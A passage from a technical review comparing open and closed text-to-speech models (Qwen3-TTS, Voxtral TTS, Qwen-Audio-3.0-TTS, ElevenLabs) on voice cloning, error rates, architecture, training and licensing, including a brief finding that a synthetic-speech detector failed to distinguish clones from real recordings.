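|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.928 | 16.026 | 3.09 | 4.46 |
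| English | 0.934 | 2.339 | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| German | 1.235 | 0.572 | 3.31 | 3.64 |
| Italian | 0.948 | 1.743 | 4.01 | 4.68 |
| Portuguese | 1.526 | 1.331 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| Spanish | 1.126 | 1.084 | 3.22 | 3.92 |
| Japanese | 3.823 | 10.646 | 6.48 | 5.71 |
| Korean | 1.755 | 1.865 | 5.64 | 5.46 |
| French | 2.858 | 5.216 | 9.05 | 9.31 |
| Russian | 3.212 | 3.878 | 7.40 | 5.38 |

Qwen3-TTS and Eleven v3 each outperform the other in five languages, but Qwen3-TTS clones voices more closely. On a set of difficult English sentences, its speaker similarity was 0.66, compared with 0.49 for Eleven v3, although Eleven v3 made fewer errors (5.8% compared with 6.5%).

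Qwen3-TTS also had the lower error rate in all 12 tests in which a cloned voice switched between Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Hu and colleagues take their own results on this test as evidence that the accent drifts less, but a speech recogniser may still identify the words despite a strong accent.

Qwen3-TTS has more trouble with text that isn't written the way it is spoken. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* includes a test of numbers, abbreviations, codes and formulas, with a language model checking whether each was read correctly. The 1.7B Base model read 79% of English numbers, dates and times correctly, but only 47% of serial numbers, codes and addresses. A company that wanted a telephone agent to read out booking references would have to spell them out in the text first.

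### Cloned voices outside clean recordings

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1.7B Base model and three other open models, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, on English read speech, office meetings, acted emotional dialogue and air-traffic radio. For the meeting recordings, three listeners heard a real clip and a synthetic version of the same words and tried to pick the real one. A perfect imitation would fool them about 50% of the time. They mistook Qwen's clone for the real clip 36% of the time when it used only the speaker embedding and 27% with in-context learning, while none of the other models exceeded 9%.

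With so few listeners, the difference between Qwen's two cloning modes could be due to chance, but Qwen's lead over the other models is large. Listeners said afterwards that they could tell clones from real recordings because the real ones had background sounds and the speakers changed pace within a sentence, while clones usually kept a steady rate. Timing and rhythm were also among Qwen3-TTS's weaker points on automatic measures.

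On those measures, the embedding mode matched the original rhythm better in all four kinds of speech, while in-context learning copied the sound of the voice more closely from clean recordings. The rhythm result contradicts Hu and colleagues, who recommend in-context learning because it preserves rhythm and intonation better. Both modes did much worse on air-traffic radio, as did every other model.

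In-context learning also depends on an accurate transcript. Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in the reference transcript and left the audio unchanged. With three-word transcripts, 65% of the generated clips were suspiciously long, a sign of repeated or invented words. The rate was below 20% for transcripts of more than eight words. Their check also flags some good clips, so the true rates are lower. Sometimes the wrong word was audible in the output, most often as the first word. A business that transcribes customers' recordings automatically should therefore avoid very short ones or use the embedding mode.

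The quality of the clones also creates a security problem. Baroudi and colleagues ran the clips through AASIST, a detector of synthetic speech. In seven of eight combinations of cloning mode and type of speech, it flagged the genuine recordings at least as often as Qwen's clones. They used the detector as released, trained on data from 2019, so a newer one might do better. Detection matters more for a model with open weights, because anyone can run it privately and no provider can refuse a suspicious request.

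### Following instructions

Hu and colleagues tested how well the models follow instructions about delivery, using the benchmark introduced in *InstructTTSEval* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese items based on clips from films, television and similar sources, with three kinds of instruction for each. Acoustic-parameter specification (APS) lists features such as pitch, speed and emotion. Descriptive-style directive (DSD) describes the delivery in free text. Role-play (RP) gives only a character or situation, such as a nervous applicant at an interview, and the model must infer how that person would sound. Hu and colleagues expand all three abbreviations incorrectly, so their labels don't reliably show what the scores measure.

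| English score (%) | APS | DSD | RP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 92.3 | 93.8 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 87.6 | 86.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-TTS CustomVoice, 12.5 Hz 1.7B | 77.3 | 77.1 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o mini TTS | 76.4 | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-TTS VoiceDesign, 12.5 Hz 1.7B | 82.9 | 82.4 | 68.4 |

Google's Gemini models lead, Flash by a wide margin. With a preset voice, Qwen3-TTS is only slightly ahead of OpenAI's small model in English, except in role-play. VoiceDesign does better, partly because it can invent a voice that fits the description.

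Gemini's lead may be inflated, because Gemini also wrote the original descriptions and judged the results. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini agreed with human judges 79% of the time on average, and 71% for role-play. It scored the original actors' role-play at 67.2%, below Gemini Flash's 80.1%. The Gemini speech models in the table date from mid-2025, so their results are weak evidence about Google's current ones. Alibaba's comparison included no ElevenLabs model.

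### Long texts

In Alibaba's own test on texts of up to 2,000 words, the 12.5 Hz model that it released for download made more errors than the 25 Hz one. Hu and colleagues give different error rates for the 25 Hz model in their text and their table. The figures here are from the table, because Qwen repeats them in the installation guide. The 25 Hz model had an error rate of 1.225% in English and 1.517% in Chinese, compared with 2.812% and 2.356% for the 12.5 Hz model. In English, the 12.5 Hz model also made more errors than VibeVoice, another open model, which had a rate of 1.780%.

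The published test settings don't fully explain how Qwen generated speech for the long texts. According to the installation guide, Qwen limited every output to 2,048 tokens. If a token here means one frame, the 12.5 Hz model would have stopped after less than three minutes, but a 2,000-word text takes more than ten minutes to read aloud. In that case, Qwen must have used a different limit for these texts or split them, and either choice could affect the error rate.

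Outside researchers found much higher error rates on long prompts. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, joined transcripts from a customer support line into prompts of up to about 2,400 words and generated speech from each one ten times. For the 12.5 Hz 1.7B preset-voice model, the average error rate was 2.6% on prompts under 500 words, 15.6% between 1,000 and 1,500 words, and 29.9% above 1,500. The 0.6B model did better on the longest prompts, at 16.6%. Hu and colleagues averaged over shorter and longer texts and used different material, which may explain part of the difference. Their 2.8% average could also include a few texts with very high error rates.

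Most of the additional errors were skips, where the model leaves out ten or more words in a row, or hallucinations, where it produces at least 20 wrong or extra words. Wang and colleagues traced both to the model's attention, the weights that determine which parts of the input influence each prediction. In some parts of the network, attention normally moves through the text in step with the speech. When it jumps ahead, the model skips words, and when it gets stuck, the model hallucinates. A 1,500-word text takes about ten minutes to read aloud, which is well within the sequence length used in training, so the errors come from the model losing track of its position in the text, not from exceeding that length.

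The voice can drift as well. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* (2026) reports that Qwen3-TTS's speaker similarity fell from 0.780 to 0.560 over a long generation. An audiobook producer could avoid most of these faults by dividing the text into short passages, but the audio would then have more joins.

Wang and colleagues at the software company Argmax also built a program that repairs skips and hallucinations. It monitors the attention weights as the model speaks. When it detects a fault, it returns to where the fault began and generates the passage again, forcing the model to follow the text in order. This reduced the 1.7B model's average error rate on the longest prompts from 29.9% to 2.8% without retraining. They could do this because they had the weights and could change how the model runs. An ElevenLabs customer who finds a similar fault in v4 can generate the passage again or report it,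 but cannot repair the model.

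## Voxtral TTS, Mistral's open-weight model

Mistral released Voxtral TTS on 23 March 2026, two months after Qwen3-TTS. The model speaks nine languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Arabic), and Mistral's hosted version can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Mistral also published the weights, but its licence, unlike Alibaba's, rules out commercial use. The download also lacks the component that converts a new recording into tokens, so people who run the model themselves can't use it to clone a voice.

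The full model has three parts and about four billion parameters, according to Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). The largest part is a language model of 3.4 billion parameters, which Mistral built from Ministral 3B, one of its small text models. A flow-matching network of 390 million parameters adds the acoustic detail, and a codec of 300 million parameters converts audio to tokens and back.

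### What a frame contains

Each frame covers 80 milliseconds, or 1,920 samples at 24,000 samples per second. Qwen3-TTS's 12.5 Hz tokenizer uses the same frame length. The encoder groups the samples into blocks of 240, which gives 100 blocks per second, then halves the rate three times and outputs 292 numbers per frame. The codec treats 256 of them as one semantic vector and replaces it with the closest of 8,192 codebook entries. It squeezes each of the other 36, the acoustic values, into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of 21 evenly spaced levels.

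Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, and choosing one of 21 levels takes log₂ 21, or about 4.39 bits. The codec therefore uses 12.5 × (13 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 2,140 bits per second, almost the same as the 2,200 of Alibaba's Qwen tokenizer. Each of Qwen's 15 acoustic codes corrects the error left by the earlier ones, so their order matters. Voxtral's codec rounds its 36 values independently, which makes it easier to generate them all at once.

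*Voxtral TTS* (Liu et al.) uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to train the codec's semantic codes to carry words. Whisper transcribes each training recording piece by piece, and its attention weights show which stretch of audio matches each piece of text. Training averages the codec's semantic vectors over that stretch and moves the average closer to Whisper's internal state for the same piece by minimising 1 − (1/L) Σ cos(z_l, h_l), where L is the number of pieces, z_l is the averaged codec vector for piece l, and h_l is Whisper's state for that piece.

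Alibaba used WavLM, a network trained on audio without transcripts, for the same purpose. Liu and colleagues argue that such networks teach a codec more about sounds than about meaning. They cite earlier research for this and publish no comparison of their own.

Mistral compared the finished codec with Mimi, the codec whose design Alibaba followed. At a similar bitrate, Voxtral's codec reconstructed a set of expressive recordings slightly better, with a speaker similarity of 0.843 against 0.829 and a word error rate of 10.7% against 11.0%. Mimi preserved the voice better at twice the bitrate, with a speaker similarity of 0.902. Alibaba's tokenizer beat the same version of Mimi by a larger margin, but on different recordings.

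### Generating 80 milliseconds of speech

Suppose the hosted model is reading "The train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon" in a colleague's voice, based on a ten-second recording, and is generating the 20th of about 50 frames. Its input is the recording's 125 frames, the text, and the 19 frames it has already generated. The model looks up a vector for each of a frame's 37 tokens and adds the vectors together, so each frame takes up one position.

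The language model turns this input into a hidden state, h, a list of numbers that encodes what should come next. One layer converts h into a score for each of the 8,192 semantic codes and for a marker that ends the audio. The model uses those scores to pick one code.

The flow-matching network, which has only three layers, also receives h. It begins with 36 random numbers and moves them towards plausible acoustic values in eight equal steps. Write x₀ for the random numbers, x₁ for real acoustic values, and t for the progress from 0 to 1. Each step is

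x_(t+1/8) = x_t + v_t / 8

where v_t is the velocity. To calculate it, the network makes two predictions, one with h and one with a row of zeros (∅) in its place:

v_t = α · v(x_t, t, h) + (1 − α) · v(x_t, t, ∅), with α = 1.2

Engineers call this classifier-free guidance. The prediction without h points towards speech in general, while the one with h points towards speech that fits this sentence and voice. A weight above 1 exaggerates the difference. If the network predicts a velocity of 0.5 for one of the 36 values with h and 0.3 without it, the guided velocity is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the value rises by 0.0675 in that step. The network can predict without h because Liu and colleagues withheld h 10% of the time during training.

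(The paper labels noise and data this way when it describes generation, but swaps the labels when it describes training. With the swapped labels, the training target it gives, x₁ − x₀, points from speech to noise, which is the opposite of the direction that generation needs.)

After the eighth step, the model rounds each value to the nearest of the 21 levels, which completes the frame. The frame joins the input for frame 21, and the codec's decoder can turn it into sound.

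The release post gives 16 evaluations per frame instead of eight, because the flow-matching network runs twice in each step. Guidance still takes less compute here than it would in the language model, which has almost nine times as many parameters. But the network has to run 16 times per frame, and Liu and colleagues identify it as the bottleneck in generation.

Mistral also tried two other ways of producing the acoustic tokens. One predicts the 36 tokens in sequence, much as Qwen3-TTS's small module predicts its 15. The other, based on an image generator called MaskGIT, starts with all the tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds. Both worked reasonably well, but listeners preferred flow matching, especially for expressiveness. The paper gives no scores for this comparison.

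Going from two steps to eight clearly improved the results, while going beyond eight added a little speaker similarity and slightly more word errors. Raising α improved most automatic scores but weakened emotion. Liu and colleagues found that an α of 1.2 worked best for professional recordings and suggest that rougher ones may need a higher value.

Mistral says the model can generate up to two minutes of audio at a time. For longer texts, its API joins several generations using a method Mistral calls "smart interleaving" but does not explain. An audiobook of a little over eight hours would need about 250 generations. The paper includes no tests on long texts, so it doesn't show how audible the joins are or whether the voice stays the same across them.

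### Training without human judges

Mistral describes its training data only as "a large speech dataset". In each example, the model learned to reproduce a recording from its transcript and a reference recording of the voice. Mistral generated the transcripts with its own speech recogniser. Liu and colleagues gave silent frames less weight, because the model could otherwise learn to produce too much silence. They also had a language model rewrite some transcripts so that the data included both "5 - 4" and "five minus four". This could help with numbers and codes, which Qwen3-TTS often misreads, but the paper doesn't test whether it does.

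Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came next. A Mistral language model wrote varied texts that continued or answered what a speaker had said in a recording, and Voxtral read each text several times in that speaker's voice. Software rather than people then chose the better clip in each pair, based on word error rate, speaker similarity, steadiness of volume, predicted listener rating (UTMOS) and scores from language models used as judges.

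For the semantic tokens, Liu and colleagues used the standard DPO formula, which needs the probability of each clip. A flow-matching network doesn't directly provide one, so they used its prediction error instead. Let E(a) be the squared difference between the predicted and correct velocities, summed over all the frames of the preferred clip a, and E(b) the same for the rejected clip b. E₀ is the corresponding error of the model as it was before this stage. The acoustic loss is

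−log σ(−β[(E(a) − E(b)) − (E₀(a) − E₀(b))])

The loss falls when the model gets better at predicting the preferred clip relative to the rejected one. Training was sensitive to this term, and dividing the errors by clip length made it unstable. Liu and colleagues used a very low learning rate. They went through the data only once, because more training on these synthetic texts made the speech sound robotic.

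On the MiniMax test, DPO reduced the German word error rate from 4.08% to 0.83% and the French rate from 5.01% to 3.22%. The rate also fell in every other language except Hindi, where it rose from 3.39% to 4.99%. Liu and colleagues noticed that the model skipped and invented fewer words and was less likely to fade in volume during a clip. Speaker similarity changed by no more than 0.01, even though it was one of the selection criteria.

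The drop in word error rate is unsurprising, since the pipeline picked winners partly by that measure. If the test's 100 German sentences average 12 words each, the improvement in German amounts to about 40 fewer word errors. A few sentences in which the earlier version broke down could account for much of that. The paper doesn't explain the Hindi result. The automatic judges may be less reliable in Hindi and may sometimes have chosen the worse clip as the winner.

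### Listening tests with stock voices

Mistral's main evidence for the model's quality is a series of blind tests with human listeners. The first set used 77 prompts, 11 of them neutral and 66 written to express a particular emotion. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect compared each pair of clips. They could rate one clip as slightly better or much better, or declare a tie. The win rates exclude ties.

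Mistral entered four of its stock voices: a British woman, a British man, an American man and a French woman. Each was compared with a rival's voice of the same gender and accent. In one version of the test, the systems had to infer the emotion from a line such as "This is the best day of my life!" The other version used only the emotional prompts and gave the systems an instruction along with the line.

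| Rival | Voxtral's win rate, emotion only in the text | Voxtral's win rate, emotion requested |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 58.3% | Not tested |
| Eleven v3 | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 37.1% | 35.4% |

Chance alone could move each of these results by six or seven points either way, and by more if ties are dropped. The win over Flash v2.5 is therefore narrow, and neither result against v3 shows a difference. Liu and colleagues write that Voxtral "consistently outperforms both ElevenLabs models" when the emotion is only in the text. The release post's description of the model as on a par with v3 fits the numbers better. Google's model won clearly in both versions, with more than 60% of the decided votes.

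The systems received their instructions in different forms. Gemini got a sentence such as "Speak in an angry tone", and v3 got an audio tag in brackets. Voxtral accepts neither, so Liu and colleagues gave it a different recording of the same speaker, acting out the required emotion. Mistral's developer guide, *Text to Speech*, calls this "voice-as-an-instruction" and presents it as a replacement for tags.

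A recording can convey much more than a tag because it shows how a particular person sounds when angry, including the pace and pitch, while a tag gives v3 only one word. Even so, Voxtral only matched v3. Its method also takes more work, since a producer who wants eight emotions from a narrator needs eight suitable recordings. And because one recording guides the whole clip, there is no obvious way to make a speaker whisper halfway through a sentence, which an ElevenLabs user can request with a tag.

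### Listening tests with cloned voices

Voxtral did better in the cloning test. Mistral took high-quality recordings of two well-known speakers in each of the nine languages, and both systems read 60 prompts in those voices. Three listeners compared the clips for likeness, naturalness and expressiveness. Voxtral won 68.4% of the decided votes, but its share varied widely by language.

Mistral's only published human comparison of cloned voices was with Flash v2.5. It tested v3 and Gemini with stock voices. The 68.4% therefore shows that Voxtral clones voices better than ElevenLabs' fast model of December 2024, but not that it clones them better than ElevenLabs' best model at the time. Eleven v4 came out six months later.

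The results by language appear below beside the automatic scores. Those come from the MiniMax test, with different voices and sentences.

| Language | Cloning win rate over Flash v2.5 | WER (%): Voxtral / v3 / Flash v2.5 | Speaker similarity: Voxtral / v3 / Flash v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.8% | 0.51 / 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.762 / 0.443 / 0.541 |
| Hindi | 79.8% | 4.99 / 8.71 / 5.08 | 0.839 / 0.707 / 0.679 |
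| Portuguese | 74.4% | 1.02 / 0.92 / 1.15 | 0.785 / 0.571 / 0.642 |
| Arabic | 72.9% | 2.68 / 3.67 / 2.86 | 0.746 / 0.546 / 0.539 |
| German | 72.0% | 0.83 / 0.45 / 1.08 | 0.721 / 0.457 / 0.489 |
| English | 60.8% | 0.63 / 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.786 / 0.484 / 0.489 |
| Italian | 57.1% | 1.32 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.739 / 0.527 / 0.485 |
| French | 54.4% | 3.22 / 2.34 / 2.26 | 0.587 / 0.339 / 0.378 |
| Dutch | 49.4% | 1.99 / 1.52 / 0.83 | 0.720 / 0.397 / 0.598 |

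Liu and colleagues do not state how many votes each language received. If three listeners each judged 60 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, and the Dutch, French and Italian results could all be ties. Each language also had only two speakers, so one voice that Flash v2.5 copied badly could explain much of a lopsided result like the Spanish one.

Voxtral beat Flash v2.5 more often with cloned voices (68.4%) than with stock voices (58.3%), which the paper takes as evidence that Voxtral adapts well to new voices. But the stock voices were all English or French, while the cloning test covered nine languages. In English and French, Voxtral's win rates with cloned voices were 60.8% and 54.4%, close to its result with stock voices. Most of the difference comes from the other seven languages, so Voxtral's advantage may lie more in Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese, Arabic and German speech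 than in cloning itself.

### Close likeness, more word errors

Voxtral scores higher than both ElevenLabs models on speaker similarity in all nine languages, by between 0.12 and 0.32. Eleven v3 also scores below Flash v2.5 in six of the nine. These scores are the best available hint of how a cloning test against v3 might have gone. Voxtral would probably have won on likeness, but v3's expressiveness, which the similarity score doesn't measure, might have narrowed the gap.

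Voxtral's largest leads in similarity did not match its largest wins in the listening test. Its biggest similarity lead over Flash v2.5 is in English, where it won 60.8% of the votes. Its leads in Hindi and Portuguese are only about half as large, yet listeners chose it far more often in those languages. Accent may have mattered more to those listeners. Mistral says listeners also judged how well each clip kept the speaker's accent, and a clone can match a voice's timbre and still sound foreign.

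ElevenLabs usually has the lower word error rate. Flash v2.5 has the lowest rate in five languages, v3 in two, and Voxtral in Arabic and Hindi. Voxtral's Hindi rate was 3.39% before DPO, well below both rivals', but it is now almost level with Flash v2.5's. Many of the gaps are tiny. In English, the difference between 0.63% and 0.33% is three or four words across the whole test.

Liu and colleagues measured these rates with a newer version of the recogniser that transcribed their training data. This would favour Voxtral if it learned to pronounce words in ways that this family of recognisers handles well, so the test is unlikely to explain its higher error rates. Because of the choice of recogniser, these rates are also not comparable with Alibaba's for the same MiniMax sentences.

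For an English telephone agent, Voxtral would give a closer likeness but might be slightly less accurate. For dubbing, the handling of accents could matter more. Mistral reports that Voxtral can read text in one language with a voice recorded in another, although it wasn't explicitly trained to do so. Given English text and a recording of a French speaker, it produces English with a French accent. ElevenLabs promises that voices cloned with v4 will have a native accent in each language. A film company may want a French character to keep the accent, but a firm that translates training videos probably wouldn't.

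### What the download leaves out

The download does not include the codec's encoder, which cloning requires. Mistral recommends running the model with vLLM, whose set-up guide, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, warns that any attempt to supply a reference recording will therefore fail with an error. Users have to choose one of the voices that Mistral provides.

Neither the paper's abstract nor the changelog makes clear that the release omits the encoder needed for voice cloning. The abstract opens with speech "from as little as 3 seconds of reference audio" and ends with the release of the weights. The model's Hugging Face page, Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists 20 preset voices and refers readers who want a custom voice to AI Studio, Mistral's online platform, but it doesn't explain the omission. Keeping the encoder private protects Mistral's paid cloning service and makes the download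 less useful for impersonating someone, a barrier that Qwen3-TTS doesn't have.

The missing encoder also limits control over emotion. Voxtral's method needs a new recording for each mood, so users of the download can only switch between presets. The download may sound as good as the voices Mistral tested, but the tests don't establish that. They cover cloning, which the download can't do, and Mistral's four flagship voices, whereas the download's 20 presets include speakers from public speech collections.

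Someone could try to train a replacement encoder to match the published decoder, but that would be a research project, and the result would still fall under the non-commercial licence. Mistral says the model inherits its CC BY-NC licence from the collections that supplied its preset voices, such as EARS for English and IndicVoices-R for Indian languages. The previous Voxtral models, which transcribe speech, came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*.

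The Hugging Face page lists call centres, sales and financial services as uses for the model, although the licence on the downloaded weights rules out most such uses. For research or a non-commercial project, the model is fairly easy to run. The weights are a single 8 GB file, and Mistral says a graphics card with 16 GB of memory is enough, but the vLLM project recommends at least 24 GB because its test used up to about 20.5 GB during server startup.

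Users who download Voxtral TTS can still do some of what Argmax did with Qwen3-TTS, such as inspecting the language model's attention or changing how it generates each frame. The Hugging Face page lists four fine-tuned versions and 12 compressed ones.

### The closed successor

Mistral has not added the encoder or published improved weights for the March model. By May 2026, it had changed only the description file, according to the file history in Mistral's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*. It instead released a successor, Voxtral Mini TTS 3, in the Voxtral 3 family, which also includthree transcription models. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) dates the family to 20 October, three weeks after Eleven v4.

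Voxtral Mini TTS 3 supports more than 35 languages and adjusts its emotion, pace and emphasis to the conversation, according to Mistral's *Voxtral 3*. For customers who need more than basic cloning, a service called Pro Voice adapts the model to a speaker from 30 minutes of audio. Mistral's *Voice*, the documentation for the new family, describes tags for emotion and pace that let developers direct the speech much as they do with ElevenLabs, a kind of control the March model lacked.

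Le Recul's French review *Voxtral 3* (2026) checked the licences eight days after the launch and found that none of the four models could be downloaded, a first for the Voxtral range. Customers can run them on their own servers, but only by arrangement with Mistral's sales team. In the changelog, Mistral promises open weights for Mistral Large 4, a general-purpose model from the same month, but not for Voxtral 3.

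Mistral deprecated the March model on 31 October, and its documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*, now directs developers to Voxtral Mini TTS 3 for new projects. Existing copies of the weights still work, and the page lists them under the same non-commercial licence.

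## Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS and the other closed rivals

Mistral's and Alibaba's newest speech models are both closed. Alibaba launched Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS as a hosted service on 20 July 2026, six months after publishing the weights of Qwen3-TTS. Its technical paper, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, reports that the model was already first on Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, although the lead over Speechify's Simba 3.2 was small enough to be due to chance. In Askable Labs' English test, the model closest to Eleven v4 was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. Customers can use the Alibaba, Speechify and Google models only through a provider, so most of v4's strongest competition came from companies with the same business model as ElevenLabs.

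### What Alibaba kept to itself

Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS has no downloadable weights, as the blogs Build Fast with AI and gmagazine point out. In its announcement, Alibaba directs developers to an API. Confusingly, several tables in the technical paper list the model under the heading "Open-source Models". That heading fits the rivals in the rows above, whose weights Alibaba downloaded for the tests.

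Alibaba replaced the model with the Qwen-Audio-3.1 series on 23 September, five days before ElevenLabs released v4. 凤凰网科技's news report on the launch, *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026), describes the series' features and price cuts and mentions no release of weights. Alibaba Cloud offers the 3.1 speech models through the API, according to its developer guide *Non-real-time speech synthesis*.

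The same team did release the weights of another model, Qwen-Audio-Jev, on 30 November (杨, 2026, *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-Jev模型*). That model judges recordings, for example by estimating whether two clips have the same speaker or whether a clip is synthetic, but it doesn't generate speech. Alibaba has opened Qwen3-TTS but kept its best speech model closed.

### One code per frame

Unlike ElevenLabs, Alibaba has explained how its closed model works. A language model predicts a sequence of codes, a flow-matching network turns them into a mel-spectrogram, and a third network converts the spectrogram into a waveform. Qwen3-TTS's 25 Hz version has the same three parts, but the new model runs at 12.5 frames per second, which halves the number of steps the language model takes.

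Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS's tokenizer describes each frame with ten numbers and rounds each to one of three levels. The model treats each of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations as a single code. One code takes log₂ 59,049, or about 15.8 bits, so the tokenizer uses about 198 bits per second. The 12.5 Hz tokenizer in Qwen3-TTS uses 2,200. For "The train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon", the new language model predicts about 50 codes, while Qwen3-TTS predicts 800.

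So few bits can't describe a voice in detail, and Alibaba trained the tokenizer to prioritise the information needed to transcribe the speech, identify the language, recognise the speaker's emotion and detect background events. During training, a large language model performed these tasks using the rounded codes.

Alibaba also tested how many codes its tokenizer needed. Its previous tokenizer, from the CosyVoice 3 model, had 6,561 codes at 25 frames per second. Halving the frame rate with the same number of codes raised the error rate on the Seed-TTS English test from 2.57% to 3.21% and cut speaker similarity from 0.736 to 0.616. Increasing the number of codes to 59,049 then lowered the error rate to 2.37% and raised similarity to 0.775. Most of the gain in similarity came from the step from 6,561 to 19,683 codes, which adds only 1.6 bits per frame. The next step of the same size added nothing.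 This sudden jump suggests that something besides the number of codes may have differed between the runs.

The flow-matching network has to supply the rest of the sound. It ordinarily receives only the codes, but in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, as in Voxtral TTS, it receives the language model's hidden states instead. A cheerful reading and a weary one might produce the same code for part of the word "platform", but the hidden states could still differ, and the network can use that difference.

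### Five stages of training

Alibaba first trained the language model and the flow-matching network separately, teaching the latter to produce spectrograms from codes. It then connected them through the language model's hidden states and trained them together. Alibaba could now use errors in the spectrogram to adjust the language model too, which taught it to keep useful detail about rhythm and voice in its hidden states. Towards the end of this stage, Alibaba switched to a smaller set of cleaner and more expressive recordings.

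The third stage used reinforcement learning on the language model alone. As with Qwen3-TTS, software scores a group of versions of each text, in this case for correct content, plausible length, variety and natural pauses. The method, called GRPO, compares every score R with the rest of its group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four versions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the best has an advantage A of about 1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the other two 0. Training makes the best version more likely and the worst less likely. The scoring software reads the codes directly, so Alibaba saves a lot of computing by not generating audio at this stage.

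None of those scores measures whether the model followed an instruction or spoke the right dialect. The training could have weakened these abilities because it didn't reward them, so Alibaba at first left out examples that involved instructions or dialects. It later added a score for the correct dialect and put the dialect examples back.

In the fourth stage, Alibaba froze the language model and trained the flow-matching network to produce clean speech in the speaker's voice even when the reference recording was bad. The training clips simulated the effects of telephone lines, echoing rooms, face masks and lost data packets.

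The last stage applied reinforcement learning, using GRPO, to the flow-matching network. Such a network normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, which leaves no choices to reward. Alibaba added a little randomness to some early steps so the network could take several paths from the same input. It rewarded the results for speaker similarity, intelligibility to a speech recogniser, and DNSMOS, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the sound quality.

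Alibaba's main tests use the same three kinds of measure that Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS was trained on. A model tends to score higher on a measure it has trained on than its speech quality justifies, so the results below probably overstate the model's quality somewhat. ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed whether it trains on similar scores.

### How it compares with Eleven v3

For its comparison with Eleven v3, Alibaba extended the CV3-Eval voice-cloning test to 16 languages. In English, v3 had an error rate of 3.61%, against 4.25% for Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. v3 also made fewer errors in German and French, but Alibaba's model made fewer in the other 13 languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Arabic. Its average error rate was 3.96%, compared with 5.10% for v3. About a third of that gap comes from Tagalog, where v3 got 12.8% of words wrong.

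MiniMax's Speech 2.8 HD, another closed Chinese model, had an average error rate of 4.00% across the same languages, almost the same as Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. Alibaba's own open model, Qwen3-TTS, made fewer errors than Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS in Chinese, English, German and French. On this measure, a customer would gain little by switching from Alibaba's open model to its closed one, at least in those four languages.

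The differences are larger on CV3-Eval's hard sentences. The Chinese error rates count characters instead of words.

| Model | English error rate | English speaker similarity | Chinese error rate | Chinese speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v3 | 5.84% | 0.489 | 10.66% | 0.503 |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | 7.37% | 0.721 | 7.42% | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B Base | 6.53% | 0.661 | 11.24% | 0.691 |
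| CosyVoice 3 1.5B | 10.55% | 0.761 | 9.77% | 0.785 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 6.71% | 0.766 | 7.44% | 0.787 |

Eleven v3 makes the fewest errors on the English sentences, but its clones are much less like the original speakers. The weaker likeness hardly matters for a stock voice on a news site, but it could matter more than one extra mistake in a hundred words to an actor who has licensed their voice.

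Alibaba measured similarity for these sentences with the ERes2Net network. On the Seed-TTS English test, it used both ERes2Net and WavLM. Its model ranked first under ERes2Net, with 0.815, but behind two other models under WavLM. The choice of network can therefore change the ranking of models with similar scores. It is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.277, especially since v3 also scored low in English, at 0.484, in Mistral's separate tests.

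The gap persists when the reference recording is poor. Given recordings with heavy echo, v3 had an error rate of 1.75%, which fell to 0.58% when Alibaba switched on ElevenLabs' noise removal. That was slightly better than Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS's 0.69%. Alibaba's model has no such switch because it was trained to ignore echo. Sound quality was similar too, but speaker similarity was 0.444 for v3 and 0.741 for Alibaba's model. There were no clean recordings of these speakers to compare with, so the similarity scores are only a rough guide. Still, a company whose customers record their voices on phones in rooms that echo would have reason to try Alibaba's model.

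Alibaba's results are not direct evidence about Eleven v4, which came out two months later with a new method of capturing a speaker's identity. Low similarity was v3's clearest weakness in rivals' tests, so repeating the hard-sentence test with v4 would show how much of the gap ElevenLabs has closed.

### Accuracy against naturalness

Alibaba could probably have made the model more accurate, but its researchers stopped because lowering error rates further made the speech less natural and expressive. They don't report how much naturalness declined with each reduction. One likely reason for the trade-off is that speech recognisers do best with clear, evenly paced speech, so a model trained heavily to reduce recognition errors learns to avoid the mumbling, hesitation and sudden changes of pace found in ordinary speech.

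The two versions on sale fit this pattern only weakly. Alibaba offers Flash for live conversation and Plus, the version in the technical paper, for high-quality recordings. According to the launch announcement, Flash had a lower average error rate than Plus across the 16 languages (3.87% against 3.96%), but Alibaba recommends Plus where naturalness matters most. Plus also matched the speaker's voice more closely.

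The finding has mixed implications for ElevenLabs. Its models often have lower error rates in English than their rivals, but listeners may not prefer a voice because its error rate is half a percentage point lower. Customers who choose a supplier by published error rates could easily end up with a duller voice.

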